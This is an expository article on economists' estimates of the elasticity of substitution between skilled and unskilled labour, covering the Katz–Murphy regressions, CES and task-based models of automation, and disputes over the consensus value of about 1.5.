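# The elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled labour: estimates, disputes and what they imply for automation

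## What the elasticity of substitution measures

The elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled labour measures how readily employers change their mix of workers when one kind becomes cheaper relative to the other. Labour economists write it as σ and use it mostly to study wage inequality. It determines how much an increase in the number of graduates lowers their pay relative to everyone else's. Economists also need it to judge, from wages and employment, how much of a widening pay gap to attribute to technology. Many forecasts of how automation will affect less educated workers assume a value for it.

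Formally, σ is the percentage change in the ratio of skilled to unskilled workers employed that goes with a one per cent fall in their relative wage. Take an economy with 50 graduates for every 100 non-graduates, and suppose graduate pay falls by 10 per cent relative to non-graduate pay. If σ is 1.5, employers now want about 59 graduates per 100 non-graduates. If σ is 0.8 they want 54, and if it is 4 they want 76. (At 1.5 the increase is 17 per cent rather than 15 because the definition holds exactly only for very small changes, and those compound.)

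Most studies estimate the inverse elasticity, 1/σ, which is the percentage fall in the skill premium when the relative supply of skilled workers rises by one per cent. The number of graduates in a given year depends on enrolment decisions that people took years earlier, so researchers usually treat supply as given and measure how wages respond to it. Freeman (1982) gave this reason for the approach in *Elasticities of Demand for Educated Labor*. Researchers then invert the estimate, so a coefficient of 0.67 becomes a σ of 1.5, and one of 0.25 becomes a σ of 4.

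### Who counts as skilled

Studies define "skilled" differently. Most American studies compare workers with a four-year college degree to workers whose schooling ended at high school. Freeman's survey covers a cross-country study by Layard and Fallon that divided workers at eight years of schooling, and a group of studies that compared blue-collar with white-collar workers. σ need not be the same under each of these definitions.

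Katz and Murphy (1992), in *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963-1987*, developed a way to measure wages and labour supply for college and high-school workers. They used 25 years of data on about 1.4 million workers from the Current Population Survey, a US government household survey. They sorted these workers into 320 groups by sex, four levels of schooling and 40 single years of potential experience, meaning years since the person would have entered the labour market. To compare similar workers over time, they measured wages only for full-time employees who had been in the labour force for at least 39 weeks of the year. To capture total supply, they counted the hours of everyone who had worked at least a week, including the self-employed.

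The skill premium in their study is the average weekly wage of college graduates divided by that of high-school graduates. They computed this ratio separately for sixteen combinations of sex and experience and averaged the results with fixed weights, so that a change in the mix of ages and sexes among graduates would not by itself change the premium. Among workers with one to five years' experience, the ratio was 1.44 in 1979 and 1.82 in 1987. Economists usually take the natural logarithm of the ratio, which here rose from 0.365 to 0.599, or about 23 log points. For small changes, a log point is very nearly one per cent.

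A wage ratio can also change because the mix of people with degrees has changed, even if the market pays the same for a given ability. Katz and Murphy judged this effect secondary because the premium moved in much the same way when they followed the same cohorts over time.

High-school dropouts and people who started college without finishing a four-year degree fit neither category. Katz and Murphy divided each of these groups between the two categories according to how closely its wages had tracked those of high-school graduates and college graduates. One person with some college counted as 0.69 of a high-school graduate plus 0.29 of a college graduate. A dropout counted as 0.93 of a high-school graduate and *minus* 0.05 of a college graduate, an oddity of the regression that makes little difference to the totals. Labour is measured in hours weighted by pay, so an hour from a group that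 typically earns 20 per cent above the average counts as 1.2 hours. A workforce with 100 units of labour from each of the four schooling groups would contain 124 college equivalents (100 + 29 − 5) and 262 high-school equivalents (100 + 69 + 93), giving a relative supply of 124/262, or 0.47.

### From the production function to the skill premium

To get from these measurements to σ, economists need a formula for how the two kinds of labour combine. Nearly all of them use the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function, in which σ is the same at every mix of inputs. In the version that Acemoglu and Autor (2012), in *What Does Human Capital Do?*, set out, with the letters changed to S for skilled and U for unskilled labour, output Y is

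Y = [θ(AU·U)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−θ)(AS·S)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

AS and AU are technology terms that multiply the effective quantities of skilled and unskilled labour. If AS doubles, each skilled worker does the work of two. Economists call such changes factor-augmenting. The parameter θ is the weight of unskilled labour in production.

Now assume competitive labour markets, so that each group's wage equals its marginal product, the extra output from one more unit of its labour. Differentiating the formula gives

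wS = (1−θ)·AS^((σ−1)/σ)·S^(−1/σ)·Y^(1/σ)

wU = θ·AU^((σ−1)/σ)·U^(−1/σ)·Y^(1/σ)

Dividing wS by wU removes Y, and taking logarithms leaves the premium equation:

ln(wS/wU) = constant + ((σ−1)/σ)·ln(AS/AU) − (1/σ)·ln(S/U)

The constant is ln((1−θ)/θ). This equation is the core of the canonical model, in which the skill premium depends on relative supply and a technology trend. Relative supply has a negative coefficient at any σ, so a larger relative supply of graduates lowers the premium. But the coefficient on technology, (σ−1)/σ, is positive when σ is above 1 and negative when it is below.

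Suppose graduates earn 1.80 times what non-graduates earn, and the relative supply of graduates rises by 10 per cent while technology stands still. The premium equation then gives these results:

| σ | Change in relative wage | New wage ratio | Change in skilled wage bill relative to unskilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −11.2% | 1.60 | −2.4% |
| 1 | −9.1% | 1.64 | none |
| 1.5 | −6.2% | 1.69 | +3.2% |
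| 4 | −2.4% | 1.76 | +7.4% |

If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.8, a 10 per cent increase in the relative supply of graduates cuts their wage advantage from 80 per cent to about 60 per cent. If σ is 4, the same increase cuts it only to about 76 per cent.

The same equation lets economists infer relative demand, which they can't observe directly. Katz and Murphy measured it as the log of relative supply plus σ times the log wage ratio, so the estimate depends on the σ assumed. If the premium rises by 5 log points and relative supply by 10, relative demand has risen by 14 log points if σ is 0.8, 17.5 if it is 1.5 and 30 if it is 4.

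The canonical model leaves out capital and other inputs, so their influence ends up in the demand term, as Katz and Murphy acknowledged. It also sorts all workers into two groups, which assumes that workers within a group can replace one another at a fixed rate. Hamermesh (1984), in *The Demand for Labor in the Long Run*, objected to such arbitrary groupings because a change in the number of one type of worker may alter how easily employers can swap two others, and researchers who fix the groups in advance cannot detect this. He preferred more flexible formulas, such as the translog, in which σ can vary with wages and quantities. The model's two inputs can equally stand for two goods, one made by skilled workers and one by unskilled workers, so σ for a whole economy reflects both substitution within workplaces and customers switching to graduate-made products as these become cheaper.

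When σ is zero, employers need the two kinds of worker in fixed proportions, say one pilot for every three cabin crew. An airline won't use more pilots per flight if their pay falls, and a surplus pilot adds nothing to output, so even a small surplus can sharply lower pilots' pay. When σ is infinite, a fixed number of non-graduates can always replace one graduate. Technology alone then sets the wage ratio, so expanding the universities cannot change it. Freeman remarked that if demand were anywhere near this elastic, it would probably not be useful to treat educated labour as a distinct input.

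When σ equals 1, the CES function becomes the Cobb–Douglas function. Relative wages fall in exact proportion to the rise in relative supply, and factor-augmenting change drops out of the premium equation because (σ−1)/σ is zero. Only changes in relative supply or θ can then move the premium.

### Gross substitutes, gross complements and q-complements

The last column of the table shows why an elasticity of 1 is the dividing line. When skilled workers become relatively more numerous, their relative wage falls, and their share of the total wage bill can rise or fall. If the elasticity is above 1, their relative wage falls by proportionately less than their relative numbers rise, so their share grows, and economists call the two kinds of labour gross substitutes. If it is below 1, the wage falls by proportionately more, the skilled share shrinks, and the two are called gross complements.

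When skilled and unskilled workers are gross substitutes in the two-input model, a larger supply of skilled workers reduces the unskilled group's share of the wage bill. It still raises the unskilled wage, as it does at any finite σ, because more skilled workers make each unskilled worker more productive. *Skilled and Unskilled Labor Are Less Substitutable than Commonly Thought* (Havranek, Irsova and colleagues, 2021) describes gross substitutes as the case in which a larger supply of skilled workers decreases the demand for unskilled workers, which is true of their share of the wage bill but not of their wage.

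Economists use a separate term for that effect on the wage itself. Two inputs are q-complements (q for quantity) if more of one raises the marginal product, and so the wage, of the other. Hamermesh showed that when there are only two inputs and returns to scale are constant, they must be q-complements. The percentage rise in the unskilled wage from 1 per cent more skilled labour is the skilled share of the wage bill divided by σ. In the running example, with 50 graduates on 1.80 times the pay of 100 non-graduates, the skilled share is 47 per cent. Ten per cent more graduates would therefore raise the non-graduate wage by nearly 6 per cent at a σ of 0.8, by about 3 per cent at 1.5 and by about 1 per cent at 4. So skilled and unskilled labour can be both gross substitutes and q-complements, as they are at the values of σ that most economists assume.

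With three or more inputs, unlike with two, more of one input can lower the wage of another. It therefore matters whether a model treats machines as a separate input or as something that makes workers more productive. Hamermesh noted that with more than two inputs, for any pair of them, the response of relative wages to quantities is no longer one divided by the elasticity of substitution, σ.

### From Hicks to the value of 1.5

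The British economist John Hicks introduced the elasticity of substitution in *The Theory of Wages* in 1932 to study how the accumulation of capital affects labour's share of income. The effect depends on whether the elasticity between capital and labour is above or below 1. The same threshold applies to skilled and unskilled workers' shares of the wage bill.

The concept began to matter for education in the 1960s, when governments and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development forecast how many graduates an economy would "need". They used fixed ratios of graduates to output in each industry, which in effect assumes that σ is zero. Early estimates, however, were very high. Bowles's 1969 comparison of countries put σ at 202 between workers with some college education and those with 8 to 11 years of school. According to Freeman, economists generally accepted such figures because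 graduates' relative pay had held up through the 1950s and 1960s even as their numbers grew.

In the 1970s, the relative pay of graduates fell across the developed world. In *Substitution of Graduate by Other Labour* (1974), the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen reanalysed the data behind the high estimates, allowing for the effect of pay on how many people get an education, and obtained values of σ between roughly 0.5 and 2. If σ is that low, expanding education can considerably reduce differences in income. Using a related model in *Labour with Different Types of Skills* (1973), Tinbergen calculated that doubling the number of people with secondary and higher education would roughly halve income differences.

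Tinbergen described the result as a race between education and technology, a phrase Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz later used as the title of their history of American schooling and wages. Technology raises the demand for skill and education raises the supply, so the premium widens when demand grows faster and narrows when supply does. In the premium equation, if AS/AU grows at a steady rate g, the premium stays constant when relative supply grows at (σ−1)g. With g at 6 per cent a year and σ at 1.5, relative supply would have to grow by 3 per cent a year.

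In 1982 Freeman put the elasticity between 1 and 2. Katz and Murphy's 1992 estimate of about 1.41, near the middle of that range, became the most cited in the field. Economists who needed a value for a model settled on 1.5, and by 2017 Cantore and coauthors were referring to "a consensus estimate around 1.5". This convention affects which cases economists study. Acemoglu and Autor, who put most estimates between 1.4 and 2, discussed an elasticity below 1 only in a footnote and used higher values throughout. Havranek and colleagues quote the claim of a consensus and dispute it. Published estimates range from below 1 to above 4, and they argue that the elasticity for the United States is probably less than 1.

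## Theory: when new technology lowers demand for unskilled workers

If σ for the United States lies between 0.6 and 0.9, as Havranek and colleagues estimate, technology that makes graduates more productive narrows the skill premium, contrary to the usual account that it widens it. This would not settle whether unskilled workers have gained or lost in absolute terms, because relative demand can move against them while employers bid up the pay of both groups. If a machinist's pay rises by 1 per cent and an engineer's by 3 per cent, the machinist earns less relative to the engineer but more than before.

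Absolute demand for unskilled labour falls when employers will hire the existing unskilled workforce only at a lower wage than before. If the number of workers in each group is fixed and wages adjust freely, new technology changes workers' pay but not how many are employed. Where a minimum wage or a union agreement keeps pay from falling, some workers lose their jobs.

### Factor-augmenting change and the unskilled wage

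In the canonical model, the unskilled wage is

wU = θ·AU^((σ−1)/σ)·U^(−1/σ)·Y^(1/σ)

AS, the technology of skilled workers, affects the unskilled wage only through output, Y. In a competitive market, a 1 per cent rise in AS raises output by s per cent, where s is the skilled share of the wage bill. The unskilled wage is proportional to Y to the power 1/σ, so it rises by s/σ per cent. A 1 per cent increase in the number of skilled workers has the same effect.

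AU, the technology of unskilled workers, enters the formula twice. A 1 per cent rise in AU changes the wage directly by (σ−1)/σ per cent. It also increases output by 1−s per cent, which adds (1−s)/σ. The total is

(σ−1)/σ + (1−s)/σ = 1 − s/σ

Skill-augmenting change therefore raises the unskilled wage at every finite σ. Unskilled-augmenting change lowers it only when σ is below s. Take again the economy with 50 graduates on 1.80 times the pay of 100 non-graduates, where s is 0.47. The percentage effects of a 1 per cent improvement are:

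| σ | AS up 1%: unskilled wage | AS up 1%: skilled wage | AU up 1%: unskilled wage | AU up 1%: skilled wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | +1.18 | −0.32 | −0.18 | +1.32 |
| 0.8 | +0.59 | +0.34 | +0.41 | +0.66 |
| 1.5 | +0.32 | +0.65 | +0.68 | +0.35 |
| 4 | +0.12 | +0.87 | +0.88 | +0.13 |

When σ is 0.4, workers' pay falls if new technology makes them more productive. For example, an airline with one pilot for every three cabin crew has little use for more productive crew unless it can find more pilots. It ends up with more crew than it needs, so their pay falls and pilots' pay rises.

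Acemoglu and Autor state that factor-augmenting change raises the wages of both groups at every σ between zero and infinity. This is true at the values they had in mind, 1.4 to 2, but making unskilled workers more productive lowers their wages if σ is below s, the skilled share of the wage bill, which can never exceed 1. This exception may matter in practice. Acemoglu and Restrepo report in the online appendix to "Unpacking Skill Bias", their paper on automation and wages, that college workers received 38 per cent of US GDP by 2008. If labour as a whole received two-thirds of GDP, that was about 57 per cent of the wage bill. At a σ of 0.6, the bottom of the range that Havranek and colleagues give, making unskilled workers more productive would then have barely raised their pay.

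### Why "gross substitutes" misleads

When σ is 1.5, a 10 per cent rise in graduates' productivity raises the non-graduate wage by about 3 per cent and the graduate wage by more than 6 per cent. Non-graduates lose only relative to graduates, although the term "gross substitutes" wrongly suggests that non-graduates' pay falls.

Specialists confuse the terms too. Acemoglu and Autor write "gross complements" beside σ > 1 when they explain why skill-augmenting change raises the skill premium. Their equation is correct, but the standard term for σ > 1 is "gross substitutes".

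In writing on AI, "substitute" usually refers to machines. Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, explain that when capital and labour are highly substitutable, as with self-checkout machines and cashiers, small improvements in technology can cause large shifts away from workers. When they are complements, as with autopilots and pilots, better technology makes workers more valuable. These effects depend on the elasticity between capital and labour, which is different from the σ estimated from the wages of college and high-school workers. A model needs equipment as a third input to include both elasticities.

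According to the same review, technology that makes labour more productive can reduce employment when labour and capital are strong complements. This is the exception from the table, with capital in place of skilled workers. For a fixed stock of capital, the wage falls if the capital–labour elasticity is below capital's share of income, roughly a third. Acemoglu and Restrepo use an elasticity of 0.8, well above that threshold.

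### How fast technology must grow to explain the premium

Suppose the ratio of skilled to unskilled wages grows by 1 per cent a year while the relative supply of skilled workers grows by 3 per cent. Let g be the annual growth of AS/AU. The premium equation becomes

0.01 = ((σ−1)/σ)·g − 0.03/σ

and solving for g gives

g = (0.01σ + 0.03)/(σ − 1)

At a σ of 1.4, the growth in supply would by itself reduce the premium by about 2.1 per cent a year. For the premium to rise by 1 per cent a year instead, technology must add 3.1 per cent. Each 1 per cent of growth in AS/AU raises the premium by only 0.29 per cent, so AS/AU must grow by about 11 per cent a year. At a higher σ, the required growth is slower, because supply reduces the premium less and each 1 per cent of growth in AS/AU raises it more.

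| σ | Growth of relative demand | Required growth of AS/AU | Lowest possible growth of the unskilled wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.8% | −19% | 9.5% |
| 1.4 | 4.4% | +11% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 5% | +5% | 1.9% |
| 4 | 7% | +2.3% | 0.6% |

Katz and Murphy's measure of relative demand grows in every row, but the required growth of AS/AU changes sign. When σ is 0.8, better technology for graduates lowers their relative pay, so the premium can rise only if technology improves much faster for non-graduates. Depending on σ, the same wages and supplies therefore imply rapid or slow progress in favour of graduates, or very rapid progress in favour of non-graduates.

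At a σ of exactly 1 the formula has no solution. In the Cobb–Douglas function that applies there, output is

Y = AU^θ·AS^(1−θ)·U^θ·S^(1−θ)

When σ equals 1, the technology terms form a single multiplier on total output, so any improvement raises skilled and unskilled wages by the same percentage. If each graduate does twice as much work, the relative price of that work halves, and graduates' relative pay does not change. The premium must then fall by 3 per cent a year, whatever the rate of factor-augmenting change. When σ is slightly above 1, a solution exists but is absurd. At a σ of 1.05, AS/AU would have to grow by 81 per cent a year.

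The last column assumes that neither AS nor AU ever declines and that the skilled share stays at 47 per cent. Under those assumptions a rising premium always comes with a rising unskilled wage. At low values of σ the rise is implausibly fast. If σ really is about 0.8, factor-augmenting change is therefore a poor explanation for a premium that rises along with supply, and something else must have shifted demand. (These calculations also take technology as given. Under directed technical change, AS/AU would itself respond to the number of graduates.)

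### Checking the model against productivity and real wages

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Unpacking Skill Bias*, applied this kind of calculation to US data. With Katz and Murphy's σ of about 1.4, AS/AU must have grown by 11.3 per cent a year between 1963 and 1987. If technology for non-graduates never got worse, total factor productivity growth, the growth in output that does not come from using more labour or capital, must have been at least the graduates' share of GDP multiplied by the growth of AS/AU. This gives 1.9 per cent a year using the 1963 share of 17 per cent, or 2.8 per cent using the average share over the period. Actual productivity growth was 1.2 per cent a year.

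This objection weakens as σ rises. With a σ of 1.63, which Acemoglu and Autor estimated for 1963 to 1992, AS/AU needed to grow by only 7.2 per cent a year. That implies productivity growth of 1.2 per cent with the initial share and 1.8 per cent with the average share, compared with actual growth of 1.1 per cent. At a σ of 4, the conflict would disappear.

Real wages are harder to reconcile with the model. By the same method, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that the unskilled wage should have grown by at least 1.95 per cent a year with Katz and Murphy's estimate, or 1.08 per cent with the later one. Instead, the real wages of men without a college education peaked in 1970 and then fell by 0.2 per cent a year, while those of women without one rose by 0.2 per cent a year. The steepest losses came between 1979 and 1992, when, as Acemoglu and Autor report, real earnings fell by 12 log points for men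 with a high-school diploma or some college, and by 20 log points for male dropouts.

A higher σ reduces the predicted growth of unskilled wages but never makes it negative. So if factor-augmenting technology alone had made unskilled wages fall, some of that technology must have got worse, which few economists would accept. Forces outside the model may have contributed, including weaker unions and a minimum wage that lost much of its value to inflation in the 1980s. Technology may also have done something other than make each type of worker more productive.

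The CES function can represent technology that lowers demand for unskilled workers as a fall in θ, the weight of unskilled labour, which shifts demand directly from unskilled to skilled workers. Acemoglu and Autor consider this a workable way to represent technology that replaces skills, but they note that it does not clearly explain what changes inside firms. Task-based models provide that explanation.

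### Automation as a transfer of tasks

In 2011 Acemoglu and Autor published a model in which employers assign tasks to workers or machines. They developed it partly because production and clerical jobs in the middle of the pay scale were disappearing, which a model with two types of worker cannot describe. Acemoglu and Restrepo adapted the approach to study the skill premium. In their version, production requires many tasks, such as welding a joint or designing a part. Unskilled workers, skilled workers and machines differ in how well they do each task, and employers assign each one to whichever can do it most cheaply. *Tasks At Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2024) reviews the later research and uses the same framework to interpret the main labour-market trends of recent decades.

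In this model, σ results from how firms organise work. If there are more graduates, their relative pay falls, and output shifts toward things that graduates make. How far it shifts depends on λ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Employers also give graduates some tasks that machines or non-graduates used to do. This reassignment makes substitution easier, so σ is at least as large as λ.

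Now suppose that machines become good enough to take over some unskilled tasks. Let δ be the proportion of unskilled work they take, with each task weighted by how productive unskilled workers are at it. Acemoglu and Restrepo show that, for small changes, the premium rises by

Δln(wS/wU) = δ/σ

Welders displaced by robots look for other unskilled work and compete with the people already doing it. The premium changes as if the unskilled workforce had grown by δ with no change in technology. If machines take 5 per cent of unskilled work, the premium rises by about 6.3 per cent at a σ of 0.8, by 3.3 per cent at 1.5 and by 1.3 per cent at 4.

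Acemoglu and Restrepo write that this effect is "not mediated by the elasticity of substitution". That is true of its direction, since automating unskilled tasks raises the skill premium whether σ is above or below 1, but its size depends on σ, which is in the denominator of their formula.

If the relative supply of graduates grows by n over the same period, the premium changes by (δ − n)/σ. In the earlier example, the premium grew by 1 per cent a year and supply by 3 per cent, so δ would be 0.01σ + 0.03. This is the growth of relative demand in the second column of the table, which is 3.8 per cent a year at a σ of 0.8 and 7 per cent at a σ of 4. Task displacement can therefore explain the same wage data at any σ, including 1. To keep the premium steady under task displacement, the relative supply of graduates has to grow at the rate δ, whatever σ is. With skill-augmenting change, it has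 to grow at (σ−1)g, so an education planner would need to know σ.

However, this would require a very large amount of automation. If machines took over 4 per cent of the remaining unskilled work every year, they would have taken over more than 60 per cent of it after 25 years. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that displacement averaged only 0.55 per cent a year across 44 US industries from 1987 to 2016. They inferred this from declines in labour's share of income that wages and capital costs could not explain. They calculate that this displacement could account for at most 0.44 percentage points of a 2.4 per cent annual increase in relative demand, but still conclude that rapid automation was a primary reason for the rise in the premium. In a companion paper, they attribute most of the change in the US wage structure to shifts in tasks, but these shifts include the creation of new tasks as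 well as automation.

### The productivity gain and the unskilled wage

Automation also makes goods cheaper, which raises output and increases demand for the tasks that people still do. Let π be the average proportional saving in cost on the tasks that machines take over. These tasks made up a share (1−s)·δ of the wage bill, so the average wage rises by (1−s)·δ·π. Unskilled workers receive this gain but lose s times the increase in the premium. Combining Acemoglu and Restrepo's results in this way gives

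Δln wU = δ·[(1−s)·π − s/σ]

If machines take over 5 per cent of unskilled work and do it at 30 per cent lower cost, the average wage rises by 0.8 per cent at every σ, with s at 0.47. Acemoglu and Restrepo take the 30 per cent saving from estimates for industrial automation. In this example, the unskilled wage falls when σ is below 3 and rises when it is above 3. It falls by 2.2 per cent at a σ of 0.8 and by 0.8 per cent at 1.5, but rises by 0.2 per cent at 4.

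More generally, the unskilled wage falls when π is less than s/(σ(1−s)). If machines are only slightly cheaper than the workers they replace, π is close to zero and the unskilled wage falls at every finite σ. If the savings are large enough, the wage rises. The higher σ is, the smaller the savings needed to prevent a wage cut. In this economy they would have to be about 60 per cent at a σ of 1.5 and 22 per cent at a σ of 4.

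Skilled workers always gain when machines take over unskilled tasks, because their work combines with inputs that have become cheaper. Using a different approach, Caselli and Manning (2019) conclude in *Robot arithmetic* that, under assumptions they consider plausible, new technology is unlikely to lower the wages of all workers, and average wages rise if investment goods become cheaper relative to consumer goods, as they have in the data. In the task model, the gain in average pay depends on firms being able to get as many machines as they want at a constant cost. If machines were scarce, their owners would keep part of the saving, and average wages could fall until supply caught up.

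Acemoglu and Restrepo also calculated that if automation had caused the entire shift in relative demand, unskilled wages would have fallen by 0.12 per cent a year from 1963 to 1992 and by 0.5 per cent a year from 1992 to 2008. If factor-augmenting change had caused it, unskilled wages would have risen by about 1.3 per cent a year in both periods. The automation estimates are much closer to what happened to the wages of men without a college education. But the calculation leaves out the growing number of graduates, which raises the unskilled wage. On the appendix's figures for 1963 to 1992, that growth would have added about 0.5 per cent a year, turning the small predicted fall into a rise of roughly 0.4 per cent. The task model explains why unskilled pay could stagnate during a period of technical progress, but on these numbers it does not predict the fall in men's wages.

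Acemoglu and Restrepo also claim that the task model has the advantage of allowing automation to change the skill premium a great deal with little growth in productivity. They calculate that, with a σ of 1.41 and given supplies of labour, automation that raises the premium by 1 per cent increases productivity by 0.18 per cent, while skill-augmenting change that raises the premium by the same amount increases productivity by 0.83 per cent. This advantage depends on σ being low. With the same income shares and a σ of 4, automation would increase productivity by about 0.51 per cent and skill-augmenting change by about 0.32 per cent.

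### Whose tasks change

The results so far assume that machines take over unskilled tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo base this assumption on evidence about industrial robots, but they point out that early factory machines took over spinning and weaving from skilled artisans, and that AI may replace tasks that skilled workers do now. When machines take skilled tasks instead, the skill premium narrows, the unskilled wage rises, and the skilled wage falls unless the savings are large enough.

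Technology can also change who does a task without handing it to a machine. Standardisation simplifies skilled work so that unskilled workers can do it more cheaply, which narrows the premium and raises the unskilled wage. Skill upgrading moves unskilled tasks to skilled workers, which widens the premium and can lower the unskilled wage. Automation has similar effects on wages, but it also reduces labour's share of national income, which skill upgrading leaves unchanged. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore argue that skill upgrading alone cannot explain why US inequality rose in recent history while labour's share fell, at least in manufacturing.

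New tasks can raise or lower the relative demand for skilled workers, depending on whether skilled or unskilled workers are better suited to them. In the industry data, the creation of new tasks was associated with lower relative demand for college workers between 1947 and 1987 and with higher relative demand between 1987 and 2016.

The table applies these results to common claims about technology and wages. Here n is the growth in the relative supply of graduates, and "task displacement" means machines take over unskilled work.

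| Claim | Does it need a value of σ? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Technology that makes graduates more productive widens the premium | Yes | True only if σ is above 1 |
| Technology that makes graduates more productive lowers the unskilled wage | No | False at every finite σ |
| Technology that makes unskilled workers more productive lowers their wage | Yes | True only if σ is below s |
| Wages and supplies reveal how fast AS/AU has grown | Yes | The answer changes sign at a σ of 1 |
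| Task displacement widens the premium | Only for the size | The increase is δ/σ |
| Task displacement lowers the unskilled wage | Yes, along with the cost saving | True if π is below s/(σ(1−s)) |
| Task displacement raises the average wage | No | True if firms can buy machines at a constant cost |
| Automating graduates' tasks narrows the premium | Only for the size | The decrease is the share of skilled work automated, divided by σ |
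| Expanding education can hold the premium steady against task displacement | No | n must equal δ |
| Expanding education can hold the premium steady against skill-augmenting change | Yes | n must equal (σ−1)g |

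## Estimates from national wage series

Many of these calculations use a σ of about 1.4, which comes from a regression with only 25 observations, one for each year from 1963 to 1987. Katz and Murphy related the log of the college wage premium to the log of relative supply and a straight-line time trend, and obtained

ln(wS/wU) = constant − 0.709·ln(S/U) + 0.033·t

where t counts years. The supply coefficient implies a σ of 1/0.709, or 1.41. The trend coefficient means that the premium would have risen by 3.3 log points a year if relative supply had stayed constant. Multiplying it by σ gives the growth of relative demand, about 4.7 per cent a year. Relative supply grew almost as fast, by 4.5 per cent a year, so the premium had hardly any trend over the period as a whole.

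The supply coefficient has a standard error of 0.150, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for σ of about 1 to about 2.5. This interval is probably too narrow, because it assumes that each year's deviation from the fitted line is independent of the last, and a year with an unusually high premium tends to follow another one. Katz and Murphy were themselves "somewhat skeptical" of an elasticity estimated from 25 observations that are not independent.

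Relative supply grew so steadily that the estimate depends on departures from its trend. Supply grew more slowly than average from 1963 to 1971, faster until about 1979, and more slowly again in the 1980s, while the premium rose, fell and rose again. In effect, the regression compares three episodes and attributes the differences between them to supply.

### Why wages and quantities cannot identify σ

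Nobody observes relative demand, so the straight-line trend is an assumption. Each year provides one equation linking the premium, relative supply and relative demand. Twenty-five years of data therefore give 25 equations with 26 unknowns (σ and the level of demand in each year), so any σ fits the data perfectly for some path of demand.

Suppose relative supply grows by 50 log points in one decade while the premium falls by 7, and supply grows by 30 in the next decade while the premium rises by 7. By Katz and Murphy's measure, relative demand grew by 50 − 7σ in the first decade and by 30 + 7σ in the second. If demand grew equally fast in both, σ is 20/14, or about 1.4. If the spread of computers added 10 log points to demand growth in the second decade, σ is about 2.1, and if demand growth slowed by 10 log points, σ is about 0.7. The same wages and quantities can therefore imply a σ above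 or below 1, depending on what is assumed about demand growth.

Peter Diamond, Daniel McFadden and Miguel Rodriguez proved in 1978 that if technology can change in any way from year to year, researchers cannot determine both σ and the bias of technical change (which input it favours) from one economy's records of inputs, output and prices. Researchers therefore have to restrict one to estimate the other.

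Katz and Murphy knew of this difficulty and plotted the path of relative demand implied by each of three values of σ. Demand grew fairly steadily with σ between 0.5 and 1, but with moderate or high values its growth slowed in the 1970s and accelerated sharply in the 1980s. To judge which path was more plausible, they measured how far employment had moved towards industries and occupations that rely on graduates. These shifts raised the relative demand for graduates by 10.2 per cent from 1971 to 1979 and by 9.9 per cent from 1979 to 1987, with little sign of the acceleration implied by a high σ. However, they thought their index overstated the shift in the 1970s and understated it in the 1980s. The index also accounted for only about a third of the demand growth implied by the model, so it could not establish the value of σ.

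### Failed forecasts and trend breaks

Adding more years of data did not make the estimate more secure. In 2008 David Autor, Lawrence Katz and Melissa Kearney extended the series to 2005 and checked how well the equation for 1963–1987 predicted later years. It predicted the premium well until 1992. After that, relative supply continued to grow slowly, so the equation predicted a steep rise in the premium, but the actual rise was much smaller.

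They responded by allowing the trend to change in 1992. They argued that computers affect "abstract" tasks, such as analysis and management, differently from "routine" ones, such as bookkeeping, so a steady shift towards graduates is too simple a description of demand.

Goldin and Katz extended the model back to 1914 in their book *The Race between Education and Technology* (2008). They combined the annual figures from 1963 to 2005 with census estimates for 1914, 1939, 1949 and 1959. In their preferred equation, demand grows faster after 1959 and more slowly after 1992. A separate term for 1949 lowers that year's predicted premium by about 12 log points. They justified this term by pointing to stronger unions and the lasting effects of wartime wage controls.

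Francis (2026) re-estimated these equations with a later version of the data in *Specification Searching in the Race between Education and Technology*. The results are close to the published ones and show how much σ depends on the assumed path of demand. The table gives Francis's estimates, except for the Katz and Murphy figure, which is their original.

| Regression | Years | Assumed path of relative demand | Supply coefficient | σ |
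|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and Murphy | 1963–1987 | Straight line | −0.709 | 1.4 |
| Autor, Katz and Kearney | 1963–2005 | Straight line | −0.370 | 2.7 |
| Autor, Katz and Kearney | 1963–2005 | Slower growth after 1992 | −0.642 | 1.6 |
| Autor, Katz and Kearney | 1963–2005 | Quadratic curve | −0.589 | 1.7 |
| Goldin and Katz | 1914–2005 | Faster growth after 1949, slightly slower after 1992 | −0.474 | 2.1 |
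| Goldin and Katz (preferred) | 1914–2005 | Faster growth after 1959, slower after 1992, separate term for 1949 | −0.626 | 1.6 |

With 18 more years of data and the original straight-line trend in demand, σ nearly doubles to 2.7. It returns to about 1.6 only when the equation allows the trend to bend. The agreement among published estimates near 1.5 is weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers chose the bends after seeing where the simpler equation failed. Francis calls this specification searching, a term from the econometrician Edward Leamer. Standard errors are calculated as if the researcher had chosen the equation before looking at the data, so here they are too small.

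The theory doesn't require demand to grow at a constant rate for ninety years, and computers might well have changed that rate. But without independent evidence of when demand growth sped up or slowed down, the equation with a break is no better identified than the one without.

Francis tested each version on years that had not been used to estimate it. On the measure used, a perfect forecast scores 1 and predicting the average premium for the test years scores zero. All three scored below zero. Katz and Murphy's equation scored −1.83 for the years after 1987, the equation with the 1992 break scored −13.46 when projected back to 1914, and Goldin and Katz's preferred equation scored −43.71 for 2006–2023. The last score exaggerates how bad the forecast was, because the measure divides the errors by the variation in the premium, which hardly moved in those years. But the equation still predicted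 a surge that did not happen, the same error as in the 1990s.

These forecast failures are evidence against steady demand growth, but they do not by themselves show that σ is wrong. Each forecast used the actual supply of graduates and extended the demand trend, so it would be too high if demand growth slowed after the sample ended, even with the correct σ.

Steady growth in demand for skilled workers is central to Goldin and Katz's account of American inequality. They wrote that the skill bias of technology "did not change much across the century" and attributed most of the rise in inequality to a slowdown in education. Their preferred equation implies that relative demand for college workers grew by 1.5 per cent a year until 1959, 4.4 per cent from 1959 to 1992, and 3.0 per cent afterwards. Francis points out that these figures contradict Goldin and Katz's argument.

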